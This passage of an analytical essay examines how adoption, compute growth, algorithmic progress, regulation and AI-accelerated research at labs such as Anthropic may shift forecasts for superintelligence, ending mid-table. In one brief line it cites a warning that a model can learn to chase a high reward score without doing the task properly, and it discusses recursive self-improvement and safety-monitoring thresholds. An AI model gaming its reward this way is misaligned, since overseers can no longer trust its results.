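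Selection also affects the figures for products in use. The Bass averages come from products that found a market, and Kohli and colleagues chose only successes, partly because data on failures are hard to find. *Lab vs. Life* mentions the Segway, virtual reality and 3D printers as heavily promoted technologies that have more or less fizzled so far. All three were on sale, and the Segway could have been described as already in use on the day it launched, but a sample of successes only would leave it out.

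Selection can also make it look as if technologies are spreading faster than they used to when they aren't. A study published in 2018 can include a technology from 1990 only if it spread within 28 years, whereas one from 1920 had almost a century. Gross and colleagues note that the more recent products in their sample seem to have developed faster, but they want a larger and more evenly spread sample before treating this as a trend.

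Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing technologies at the start and following all of them, including those that companies abandon. Dechenaux's team did this with 805 attempts to commercialize inventions from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. AI forecasters rarely have a list that includes the failures. The methods behind today's chatbots look like an obvious route to powerful AI partly because the methods that failed now get little attention.

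### The ingredients of superintelligence

Superintelligence is not in use, so the comparison could apply only to the parts that developers would build it from. The table sorts seven possible parts by whether they are already in wide use, and lists what a laboratory would still need before it could rely on each one.

| Possible ingredient | Status | What a laboratory still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Large neural networks | In wide use | Larger or better-trained versions |
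| AI chips | In wide use | More of them, and electricity to run them |
| Cloud services | In wide use | More data centers |
| Coding agents | In wide use | Greater reliability on long research projects |
| Continual learning (a model keeps acquiring lasting skills after training) | In research | A method that works in the largest models |
| New hardware (chips based on different physical principles) | In research | A working design, factories and software |
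| Brain emulation (a detailed computer simulation of a particular brain) | In research | Ways to scan a brain and model its cells, and enough computing power |

If superintelligence needs only ingredients already in wide use, developers can skip most of the delay that the historical studies measured, because the chip industry exists and programmers already know how to use AI. The main uncertainty is how far developers have to scale up and refine what they have. An expert who based a forecast on the century-long history of solar power should then move it earlier. Most AI forecasters instead extrapolate from the progress of neural networks and chips, so they already count these ingredients as available. Subtracting more years because the technology is already in use would count the same advantage twice.

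If superintelligence requires a technology that is still in the laboratory, wide use of other technologies cannot make up for its absence, and the arrival date depends on the slowest necessary technology. Suppose that continual learning and new hardware each have an independent 50% chance of ever working well enough. The chance of superintelligence is then 25% if it needs both and 75% if either is enough. The number of separate routes therefore matters as much as the odds of any one of them, and a forecaster who focuses on a single favorite route will probably be too pessimistic about the overall chance.

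The three research ingredients also differ in how many of the usual steps from discovery to market they must go through. A new learning method is software, so a developer can use it in its next model without needing a factory, a distributor or customers. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI trained its first GPT model on it the following year. The intervals of 7 to 18 years between discovery and market would greatly overstate the delay for such an advance. They also don't measure how long the discovery itself will take, because the studies count only from the time it is made.

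New hardware is closer to the historical cases. A company that needs hundreds of thousands of chips can't use a single working one from a university laboratory, so new hardware must still go through almost all of the manufacturing stage, although it doesn't need consumer demand. Brain emulation has the longest way to go, because it needs advances in scanning and neuroscience as well as in computing. The survey finding that half of licensed inventions fail would understate its risk of failure, since those inventions had usually reached the prototype stage.

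Opinion is divided on whether the existing ingredients are enough. Most researchers in the Cybernews poll thought that superintelligence needs a fundamental breakthrough, but that could be a new training method that runs on existing chips. The answer can change a forecast considerably. A forecaster might give superintelligence a 50% chance within ten years if existing ingredients suffice and 20% if they do not. Her overall estimate would be 41% if she were 70% confident that they suffice, and 29% if she were only 30% confident. The number of people who use chatbots should hardly affect that confidence, because a very popular technology can still lack something superintelligence requires.

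Existing use is much more helpful for predicting the adoption date. Because the accounts, devices and data centers already exist, a superintelligence would be more like a replacement for an old product than the start of a new market. In the sample that Gross and colleagues studied, replacement products took a median of 27 years from invention to widespread use, compared with 35.5 years for products that needed new markets. The two groups contained only nine products, and two of the four that needed new markets, the cash machine and the video recorder, took 27 years or less, so the difference is suggestive at most. A superintelligence would use the existing infrastructure but might still need new approvals, because hospitals and courts that had approved an older model would have good reason to test the new one.

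### Building it without spreading it

Critics can object to the whole comparison because superintelligence could be developed in a laboratory without a product. In the scenario *AI 2027*, a company develops it in relative isolation, with AI systems doing the research. If that is possible, the speed of adoption affects only what happens afterwards. There is some precedent for a single determined customer taking the place of a market. Gross and colleagues mention research linking the relatively quick early development of nuclear power to military demand during the Second World War.

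The best reply is that developers cannot teach their systems everything they need in a laboratory. In slides presenting the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing, so adoption "puts a speed limit on innovation." *Lab vs. Life* gives several reasons why this could be true. Firms keep valuable knowledge secret, and employees often have know-how that nobody has written down. Laboratory tests can also mislead. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

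The reply is weaker for programming and mathematics, where a computer can check much of the work. Advocates of early dates add that a system with superhuman programming skill might also have learned to plan and to correct its own mistakes, and could apply those skills elsewhere with little outside feedback. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about how far such skills carry over, which nobody knows.

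Even if developers need feedback from use, they may not need to wait for widespread adoption. In a market of a billion eventual users, the average Bass values imply about 36 million users after one year, which is enough to expose most common failures. Suppose that superintelligence is five generations of AI away. It would take 31 years to arrive if developers had to wait until each generation was spreading fastest before building the next, but only five if they learned what they needed in each generation's first year. However, more users would not shorten slow tests such as drug trials.

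A company might fully automate AI research with few outside users, because its own engineers can supply the tasks and judge the results. It has fewer ways to check its system's work in medicine, law and economic policy, so it would need outside users or partners there, unless the automated researchers found a way to learn those fields without practice.

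## How use of AI in the economy changes the date

About a billion people now use AI, most of them lightly. Their use can bring superintelligence closer, mainly because it pays for computing power and shows developers where their systems fail. It can also delay superintelligence if people who dislike the effects of AI persuade governments to restrict it. Weak demand would postpone a laboratory's first superintelligence by about a year, based on common estimates of how fast AI improves. The delay would be much longer if better algorithms depend on ever more computing power, or if AI can learn some skills only from years of use in the real world.

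### How much people use AI

On December 2, OpenAI told reporters that more than 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), which puts weekly users at over 1.2 billion. The weekly figure is probably somewhat too high, because OpenAI says its method can count people more than once if they have several accounts or devices (Radar Digital, *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, 2026).

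ChatGPT is gaining users more slowly than before, but its number of paying customers is growing quickly. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a Chinese report, lists OpenAI's published figures. Weekly users more than tripled from 250 million in October 2024 to 800 million in October 2025, then grew by half over the following year. Since February 2026, weekly users have risen by about a third and paying customers by about 70%.

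Surveys reported in the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* found that 39.2% of employed American adults used generative AI for work in a given week in the second quarter of 2026, up from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024. Workers used it during 6.3% of all work hours, up from 4.1%, and estimated that it saved 2.2% of hours, up from 1.6%. For AI users with a 40-hour week, this averages about six hours of use and two hours saved.

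The hours are rough estimates because respondents choose from broad ranges, such as one to four hours a day. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports the midpoint between the lowest and highest totals that fit the answers. Figures for single occupations are also noisy. Among scientists, the share of hours rose from 3.2% in the third quarter of 2025 to 12.7% two quarters later, then fell to 10.1%.

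The table compares measures of AI use from spring 2026. The first and third come from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, which reports that only a quarter of users use AI every day.

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| People who use generative AI at all | 62% |
| Workers who used it for their job in the past week | 39% |
| People who use it every day | About 15% |
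| Work hours during which people use it | 6.3% |
| Work hours it saves | 2.2% |

The lower rows better indicate how far people rely on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about doctors in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Most American doctors told the American Medical Association that they use AI, but for many this means software that transcribes their notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, one percentage point more than in 2023.

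Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, describe adoption as "widespread but shallow." They showed workers the ten most important tasks in their own occupation and asked which ones they did with AI. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use AI, but use does not exceed 70% for any task. People who do nearly identical work therefore differ a great deal in how they use AI. Workers who already use it for one task are more likely to start using it for others, perhaps because they only have to learn the basics once. If so, workers will use AI for more of their tasks over the next few years even if the models stop improving.

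AI has spread quickly by historical standards. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, measures each technology's adoption from its first mass-market product. On that basis, AI spread at work about as fast as the personal computer had, and its overall use grew faster than that of either the computer or the internet. But the comparison favors AI, because a family that wanted a computer in the early 1980s had to buy an expensive machine, whereas anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people who bought dial-up internet in the 1990s had often practiced at work or at a friend's house while they waited for prices to fall. Chatbot users don't have to wait, but they still have to learn what to use a chatbot for.

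LEAP's experts forecast that AI will assist 18% of American work hours by 2030. To rise from 6.3% to 18% by the end of 2030, the share would have to grow by about 26% a year, slightly less than its recent 28%. If it instead kept adding the same number of percentage points each year, it would reach only 12%. The experts therefore expect AI use at work to keep growing at roughly its present percentage rate.

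### How customers pay for computing power

Anthropic took in $17 billion last quarter and OpenAI $10 billion, according to Mediasat, though Anthropic had only about 40 million customers while OpenAI had 100 million subscribers and a billion free ChatGPT users. Revenue evidently depends less on how many people have tried AI than on how heavily some of them use it. A student who occasionally asks a free chatbot a question costs the developer money, while the fees from a software company that runs coding agents all day may fund a good deal of research.

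Even so, customers cover only part of the cost of the chips and data centers. At last quarter's rate, Anthropic and OpenAI would take in a combined $108 billion a year. The news site TechInformed puts the 2025 capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at $412 billion, or about 1.31% of American GDP. Not all of that went into AI, but it far exceeds what AI customers could have paid. Investors and the profits of older businesses make up much of the difference. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). That is nearly five quarters of its current revenue.

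Investors fund computing power based on the adoption they expect, so it can keep growing for some time while actual use lags behind. But if a disappointing year convinced them that most firms would never rely on AI, they could withdraw their money long before revenue fell, and growth in computing power could stop suddenly.

In the short run, customers also compete with researchers for chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) imagine a company that uses 66% of its computing power to make its models more capable. Their plan for slowing AI down would cut that share to 20% and use 51% to serve customers. A very popular product could cause a similar shift without such a plan, if selling computing time became more profitable than using it for research.

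A developer that is short of chips can also outbid other buyers. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the five developers with the most computing power had access to less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Taking over the rest would a little more than double their supply, but they could do this only once.

Demand for AI also attracts talent. A company with high revenue can offer researchers large salaries and valuable shares, and students choose fields where they expect to find work. The effect on when superintelligence arrives is hard to estimate because a successful company hires many of its researchers from rivals, which helps that company more than the field as a whole.

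### What weaker demand would do to the date

A simple calculation shows how much the growth of computing power matters. Suppose that superintelligence needs 10,000 times today's effective compute. If computing power grows fourfold a year and better algorithms make it six times as productive each year, effective compute grows 24-fold a year. The wait is then

ln(10,000) / ln(4 × 6) = 2.9 years.

The wait becomes 3.7 years if weak adoption cuts the growth of computing power to twofold, and 5.1 years if computing power stops growing. Even then, the delay is modest because better algorithms account for more than half of the progress in this example.

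Slower adoption would delay superintelligence by more than faster adoption would bring it forward. Halving the growth factor from four to two delays superintelligence by about ten months, while doubling the factor to eight would bring it forward by only six months.

All three inputs are assumptions. The factor of 10,000 is little more than a guess. The fourfold growth in computing power is close to the estimate by Genewein and colleagues, whose figures for growth in spending and the fall in chip prices multiply to 3.75. They put algorithmic progress at only threefold a year, which lengthens the wait to 3.8 years. With their figures, the wait would be 6.1 years if spending stopped growing but chips kept getting cheaper, and 8.4 years if computing power did not grow.

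Other estimates of algorithmic progress are much higher. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates how quickly developers learn to match an existing model with less computing power. A commenter calls its estimate too high, partly because developers may tune newer models to do well on the tests. Matching an old result is also easier than producing a new one. Adoption matters less if algorithms improve quickly on their own. If they improved 60-fold a year, the wait would be 1.7 years, and a complete halt in the growth of computing power would add only about seven months, compared with 4.6 years under threefold progress.

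Weak demand also has a limited effect in the short term, because companies order chips and start building data centers well before they use them. Suppose demand collapses tomorrow, but orders already placed keep computing power growing fourfold a year for two more years, after which growth falls to twofold a year. In the first example, superintelligence would arrive after about 3.1 years instead of 2.9, a delay of three months. A forecaster who expects superintelligence by 2029 can therefore largely ignore next year's adoption figures, but they matter to one who expects it in the 2040s, because a weak market would have many years to slow the growth of computing power.

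### If better algorithms need more computing power

These calculations treat algorithms and computing power as independent, which they are not. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, and some ideas help only in very large models.

For example, experiments cited in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* found that the transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM, an older design, grew with the scale of training. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient in small training runs of about 10^15 operations and 28 times as efficient at 10^17. By extrapolation, it was about 91 times as efficient at the scale its inventors used in 2017. Researchers with only small computers would have seen a useful improvement but missed most of its value.

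Other improvements work at any scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) classes the transformer as dependent on computing power, but lists several important advances that are not, including FlashAttention, a way of using a chip's memory more efficiently. Its experiments on small models suggest that these independent advances account for a large part of recent gains. Even these advances may take many chips to discover. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) gives the example of methods for dividing work among chips, which engineers can test only on many chips at once, even though the tests may require few operations in total.

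The next table repeats the example with three assumptions about how much algorithmic progress depends on the growth of computing power. In the middle column, half of the sixfold yearly gain (on a logarithmic scale) slows in proportion when that growth slows, and in the last column all of it does.

| Yearly growth of computing power | Algorithms independent | Half dependent | Fully dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
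| Fourfold | 2.9 years | 2.9 years | 2.9 years |
| Twofold | 3.7 years | 4.5 years | 5.8 years |
| None | 5.1 years | 10.3 years | Never |

The date is ten months later with a slump than with twofold growth in the first column, and almost three years later in the last. "Never" is too strong for the real world, because researchers could keep running experiments on their existing computers. But the column shows why people who agree about today's growth rates can disagree about the importance of adoption. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives this as one reason his own forecast could be too early. He expects computing power to become scarce around 2028 and worries that algorithmic progress may have depended on it more than he assumed.

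In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) thinks that algorithmic progress probably depends little on ever-larger training runs. If companies compare algorithms every few months, their training runs barely grow between comparisons, so little of the measured gain can come from the larger scale. Davidson is guessing that companies measure progress this way, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle the question. His argument also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments.

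On December 4, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, stated in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability gains in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the statement, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than that in a single training run.

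Taken alone, this suggests that adoption has little influence on the laboratory date, since a company that doesn't need larger training runs doesn't need customers to pay for them. But Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success) use so much of it. Both statements can be true, because a company can spend far more on finding a good training method than on the final training run. A fall in revenue would then mostly hurt the search for better algorithms. Anthropic's experience therefore fits the middle column of the table better than the first, although Kaplan gave no figure for how strongly the date depends on adoption.

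In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread about the disclosure, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" models in Kaplan's statement could exclude the largest ones. He guesses that Anthropic's top models exceeded 10^26 operations.

### Backlash and regulation

Wider use gives more people a reason to object to AI, such as losing work to it or being harmed by its mistakes. Governments can respond by restricting either the release of new models or their development. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that holding finished models back for testing does not slow the growth of capabilities. Holding them back delays adoption and affects the laboratory date only indirectly, through lost revenue and feedback. Limits on computing power or on the use of AI in research delay the laboratory date directly.

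On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a restriction of the second kind. He wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before it uses a new frontier model to build the next one, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. If superintelligence is four generations away, the waits would total 8 to 12 months, but they would delay it by less than that because researchers could keep working with older models in the meantime.

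Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version of this rule and has postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said that Anthropic needed the time to strengthen its safeguards and that no safety incident had prompted the delay, so it is not an example of public backlash. Tech Trenches doubts that the delay means much, since nobody outside the company saw the original schedule and Anthropic decides when the pause ends.

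Dean and Larsen's plan would also delay the laboratory date. Cutting the share of computing power for capabilities research from 66% to 20% would leave that research with less than a third of its original computing power. With effective compute growing 24-fold a year, a company would make up this one-time loss in about four and a half months if its algorithms kept improving at the same rate. The algorithms would probably improve more slowly, though, because researchers would have fewer chips for their experiments.

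Existing laws may miss some of the systems they were meant to cover. 机器之心 reports that California and New York set the threshold for their frontier model rules at 10^26 training operations, which many of Anthropic's recent models would not reach. Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25. A fixed threshold becomes less effective each year as algorithms improve.

### Can a laboratory get there largely alone?

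So far, the use of AI in the economy has affected the arrival date of superintelligence only through money and politics. Its effect is more direct if AI has to learn by doing, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, than if a company can build superintelligence largely in isolation, as in the *AI 2027* scenario.

The two camps disagree less than it may seem about when a laboratory will build superintelligence, because most of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about when AI will affect society, which they expect to happen later. They expect these effects to be slow even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly, and they write that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their thesis. A reader could accept nearly all of this and still expect a laboratory to build superintelligence in 2030. But Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI systems can improve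 themselves into superintelligence, because some obstacles to building powerful systems lie outside the systems and better technical design cannot remove them.

Self-driving cars are the best example in *Lab vs. Life*, which describes how Waymo's cars began honking at one another in the middle of the night after crowding into a parking lot where they waited between rides. The engineers had probably not thought to simulate a lot full of their own cars. Failures like this appear only when a system is used in the real world in large numbers, and each round of trials takes time. A system that manages a hospital or a supply chain could have many such problems, some of them far more serious.

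Narayanan and Kapoor also observe that AI companies now put more effort into building products and helping customers use them. OpenAI, for example, sends engineers to work with the tractor maker John Deere and with farmers on personalized advice about pesticides. Narayanan and Kapoor take this shift as a sign that companies are coming to accept that they can't skip the hard work of adoption by racing to superintelligence. But the companies may just want the revenue, and they can sell products while pursuing superintelligence.

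Unreleased models provide evidence for the other side. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 186.3 on the company's index of benchmark results, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. Anthropic achieved this difference before any customer had tried the new model, and it is larger than the difference between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The company also runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, artificial tasks that score a model's attempts, so it can give its models a great deal of practice without customers.

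Narayanan and Kapoor's side has two good replies. First, the internal model builds on earlier ones that millions of people had used, so its score doesn't show what Anthropic could have done without them. Second, benchmark scores can mislead, as Epic's own tests of its sepsis tool did. Artificial tasks also have flaws. Kaplan warns that intense training can amplify the effect of a badly designed reward, so that a model learns to pursue a high score instead of doing the task properly.

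*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a study by MIT researchers (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), tested AI models on thousands of text-based tasks from American jobs and had experienced workers grade the results. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the share of results that a manager would accept without edits rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Models improved on both short and long tasks in many kinds of job. If this improvement continues, they will succeed at 88–97% of such tasks by 2030. Mertens and colleagues treat this projection as an upper bound.

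These results support both sides. Models could already do most of the sampled tasks when workers used AI for only a small share of their hours, so capabilities have advanced without wide adoption. But a manager who must redo or correct three results in ten has to check all ten, which helps explain why people don't use AI more. The tasks also came with written instructions, and much of the difficulty of a real job is knowing what the instructions should be. To find out how much feedback matters, researchers would need to compare fields where developers get a lot of data from users with similar fields where they get little.

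Some of the dispute concerns whether superintelligence is possible in every field. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform well-trained teams of people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, because such teams are already close to the limit of what is predictable. Alexander replied that evolution never selected people for forecasting, so there is no reason to think people are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability comes mostly from tools and training, which continue to improve. If they are right about forecasting, no system will greatly surpass people at it, but a system could still count as superintelligent under a definition that requires it to excel in practically every field rather than all of them.

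Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself, which they considered a distant prospect in 2025. Evidence since then counts against them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz discusses a METR investigation that found Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, probably in large part because AI does some of the research. This is still far from AI improving itself without people, and the speedup occurred in the kind of work where laboratories least need outside users.

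This supports an early date for automated AI research, but it is weak evidence about fields such as medicine and law. Narayanan and Kapoor think their position is hard to combine with that of *AI 2027*, and they expect that if they are wrong, they will be entirely wrong. A forecaster who is unsure which side is right should therefore give substantial probability to both early and late dates, rather than confidently predict a date in between.

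### The diffusion gap

The "diffusion gap" is the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI doing half of them. Alexander's median estimate for it is ten years, with a 25% chance that it lasts less than three. He declines to give a 75th-percentile estimate because he thinks other changes would have made the idea of diffusion obsolete by then.

Alexander thinks the gap could be short because AGI could manage its own adoption. A firm that buys computers needs technicians and security experts to run them, as well as special software. An AGI could do the technical work itself, starting the day after the firm signs the contract, and could train the employees. This would not help where the law requires a human to do the job, and Alexander attributes almost all of the chance of a gap longer than ten years to regulation. But he notes that regulation has delayed even Waymo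 by only about five years, and he expects AGI's success in unregulated jobs to persuade regulators elsewhere.

For the "superhuman gap", which starts at the same point, Alexander's median is four years, with a 25% chance of less than 1 year and a 75% chance of less than 10. Despite this shorter median, superhuman AI might not come first, because the two ranges overlap so much. If the gaps are independent and each roughly follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, superhuman AI comes first about 64% of the time. This probability would be different if the gaps were linked, for example because a superhuman AI would speed up the adoption of all AI.

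Current figures offer a loose check on the ten-year median. The share of American work hours that AI saves has grown by about 20% a year since 2024. At that rate, it would reach half of all hours in about 2043, close to 2044, the sum of Alexander's median AGI date and median diffusion gap. The agreement is partly luck, because knowledge work is only part of all work and is easier for AI to take over, growth usually slows as a technology approaches full use, and an AGI would be far more useful than current systems.

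Alexander is much less certain about a third interval, between AGI and an AI that could advance technology by a century in one year if it controlled laboratories and factories. He gives a 25% chance that this interval lasts less than 2 years and a 75% chance that it lasts less than 50 years, partly because even such an AI might have to wait for each generation of tools to spread.

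## How use of AI inside the laboratories changes the date

The date when a laboratory first builds superintelligence may depend most on how a few AI companies use AI themselves. When a company gives a new model to its own researchers, they may finish the next one sooner. That model can do more of the research, so the one after it may arrive sooner still. This loop could bring superintelligence forward even if the rest of the economy kept using AI as little as it does now.

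AI companies already use AI far more than most employers do. According to The Decoder, Claude writes more than 90% of Anthropic's code, and one employee had written no code for about five months.

### What a partial speed-up is worth

Writing code faster does not speed up research by the same factor, because researchers also have to choose experiments, wait for them to finish and interpret the results. Suppose that AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole then runs

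1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

times faster. The unchanged part still takes 1 − *s* of the original time, and the other part shrinks to *s*/*k*. With *k* = 10, automating half the work makes the whole 1.8 times faster, and automating 80% makes it 3.6 times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

If a company automates a share *s* of its research, the research as a whole can never run more than 1/(1 − *s*) times faster, however fast the AI is. A company whose AI does 80% of the research ten times faster than before therefore gains more by automating another 15% (which raises the overall speedup from 3.6 to 6.9 times) than by making the AI ten times faster again (which raises it to 4.8).

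Most of the speedup comes from automating the last part of the work. At *k* = 10, automating the first 10% raises the pace by only 10%, while going from 80% to 90% raises it from 3.6 to 5.3 times the original. A company could therefore spend years handing work to AI with little visible effect, then speed up greatly as it automates the last few tasks.

The formula is only a rough guide because it assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. If thinking became much faster while experiments stayed slow, researchers could plan each experiment more carefully and run fewer of them, and the formula would understate the gain. It would overstate the gain if people had to spend much of the saved time checking the AI's work.

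### When the loop accelerates and when it fades

Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research at a company with a fixed stock of chips, doubling the efficiency of its algorithms lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If doubling the total research effort to date more than doubles algorithmic efficiency, each doubling of efficiency arrives sooner than the last. If it less than doubles efficiency, each doubling takes longer, and progress slows until it depends mainly on new chips.

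Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles when total effort doubles once. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^((1−*r*)/*r*) times as long as the one before. The table shows how long ten doublings take if the first takes a year.

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 25 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6.3 years |
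| 2 | 29% shorter | 3.3 years |

Forecasters who expect *r* to be above 1 describe a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves rapidly without any new hardware. The value of *r* is hard to measure from past progress because companies were also hiring researchers and buying chips while their algorithms improved. The calculation also assumes that AI does all the research. While people still do a substantial part of it, doubling AI's contribution speeds up only the rest, so the feedback loop is weaker than the table implies.

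### Evidence from inside Anthropic

The best public evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

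Part of the evidence is an index that Anthropic calculates from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

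The estimate also depends on models the public cannot test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Without them, the scores could show a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. On his site TheZvi, Mowshowitz calls that a valid reading of the public data, but he never found it convincing and thinks the internal models rule it out.

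METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez says that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI.)

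But a breakthrough can raise the pace for longer than that suggests. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Those models appeared in 2024, so they do not explain a change that began a year later, but they show that AI progress can accelerate without AI doing the research. METR warns that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. It says its estimate could also be too low, among other reasons because there are signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

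Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. It does have a record of criticizing Anthropic. In a May review, METR (2026) found that the company had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from its models automating research was very low. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR accepts no payment from AI companies for its work, though they give it access to their models.

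The finding matters for Anthropic because, as Rodriguez explains, the company promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In August, Anthropic said that its models had not reached that threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote after the assessment that the models appear to have crossed it. But the threshold covers only the speed-up from AI. If other causes account for a fifth of the acceleration, AI alone has slightly less than doubled the pace of progress.

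A forecast depends less on the current pace of progress than on whether AI will sustain that pace or keep raising it. Suppose that superintelligence is ten years away at the old pace, and that AI has doubled the pace. If the doubling is permanent, the wait falls to five years. If the pace drops back to 1.3 times the old one, the wait is 7.7 years. If the pace keeps doubling every year, the wait is 2.2 years.

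### How the AI Futures Project moved to 2027

Five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland and colleagues used it to revise the AI Futures Project's forecasts. They calculated that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. The figure is easy to reproduce. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, and

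2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7.

Splitting the doubling on a logarithmic scale gives 2^0.8, which also rounds to 1.7. With the first method, METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 becomes 1.2 to 2.1. The lower estimate of 1.4, which includes other companies' models, becomes 1.3.

Lifland and colleagues stress that making research 1.7 times as fast overall requires much more than making employees 1.7 times as productive. If half of the research time were spent waiting for experiments, employees who did the other half 1.7 times as fast would raise the overall pace by only 26%.

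The estimate surprised the group. In August, it had thought that AI was advancing 70–90% as fast as in its scenario *AI 2027*. Even the most aggressive version of its model, which used Daniel Kokotajlo's assumptions, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November. The group now estimates that this speed-up is five months ahead of the scenario.

After the group published *AI 2027* in 2025, its forecast date for superintelligence slipped to 2034 by the start of 2026, but by April it was moving earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder", AI that a leading company would value more than all its human software engineers, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

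Two judgments contributed to that change. Kokotajlo now thought that the length of the software tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He had also lowered the task length he considered necessary for an Automated Coder from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

By August Kokotajlo's median was November 2027. The other two authors still had later medians, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland. They differed even more about how late it could be. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance by April 2030, and Lifland by October 2070.

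The method that Lifland and colleagues preferred in August extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. It subtracts 1 from the speed-up factor, so that no speed-up counts as zero, and assumes that the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current factor of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and a factor of 20 for an Automated Coder. The wait is then

log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) × 5 ≈ 21 months,

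which leads to May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a faster doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would bring the date forward to late 2027.

In November, the group focused on a later milestone, the "Superhuman AI Researcher", when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on a team of the best human researchers working without AI. All the authors now think this will likely happen in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028. The table shows the dates their methods gave for the Superhuman AI Researcher.

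| Method | Date |
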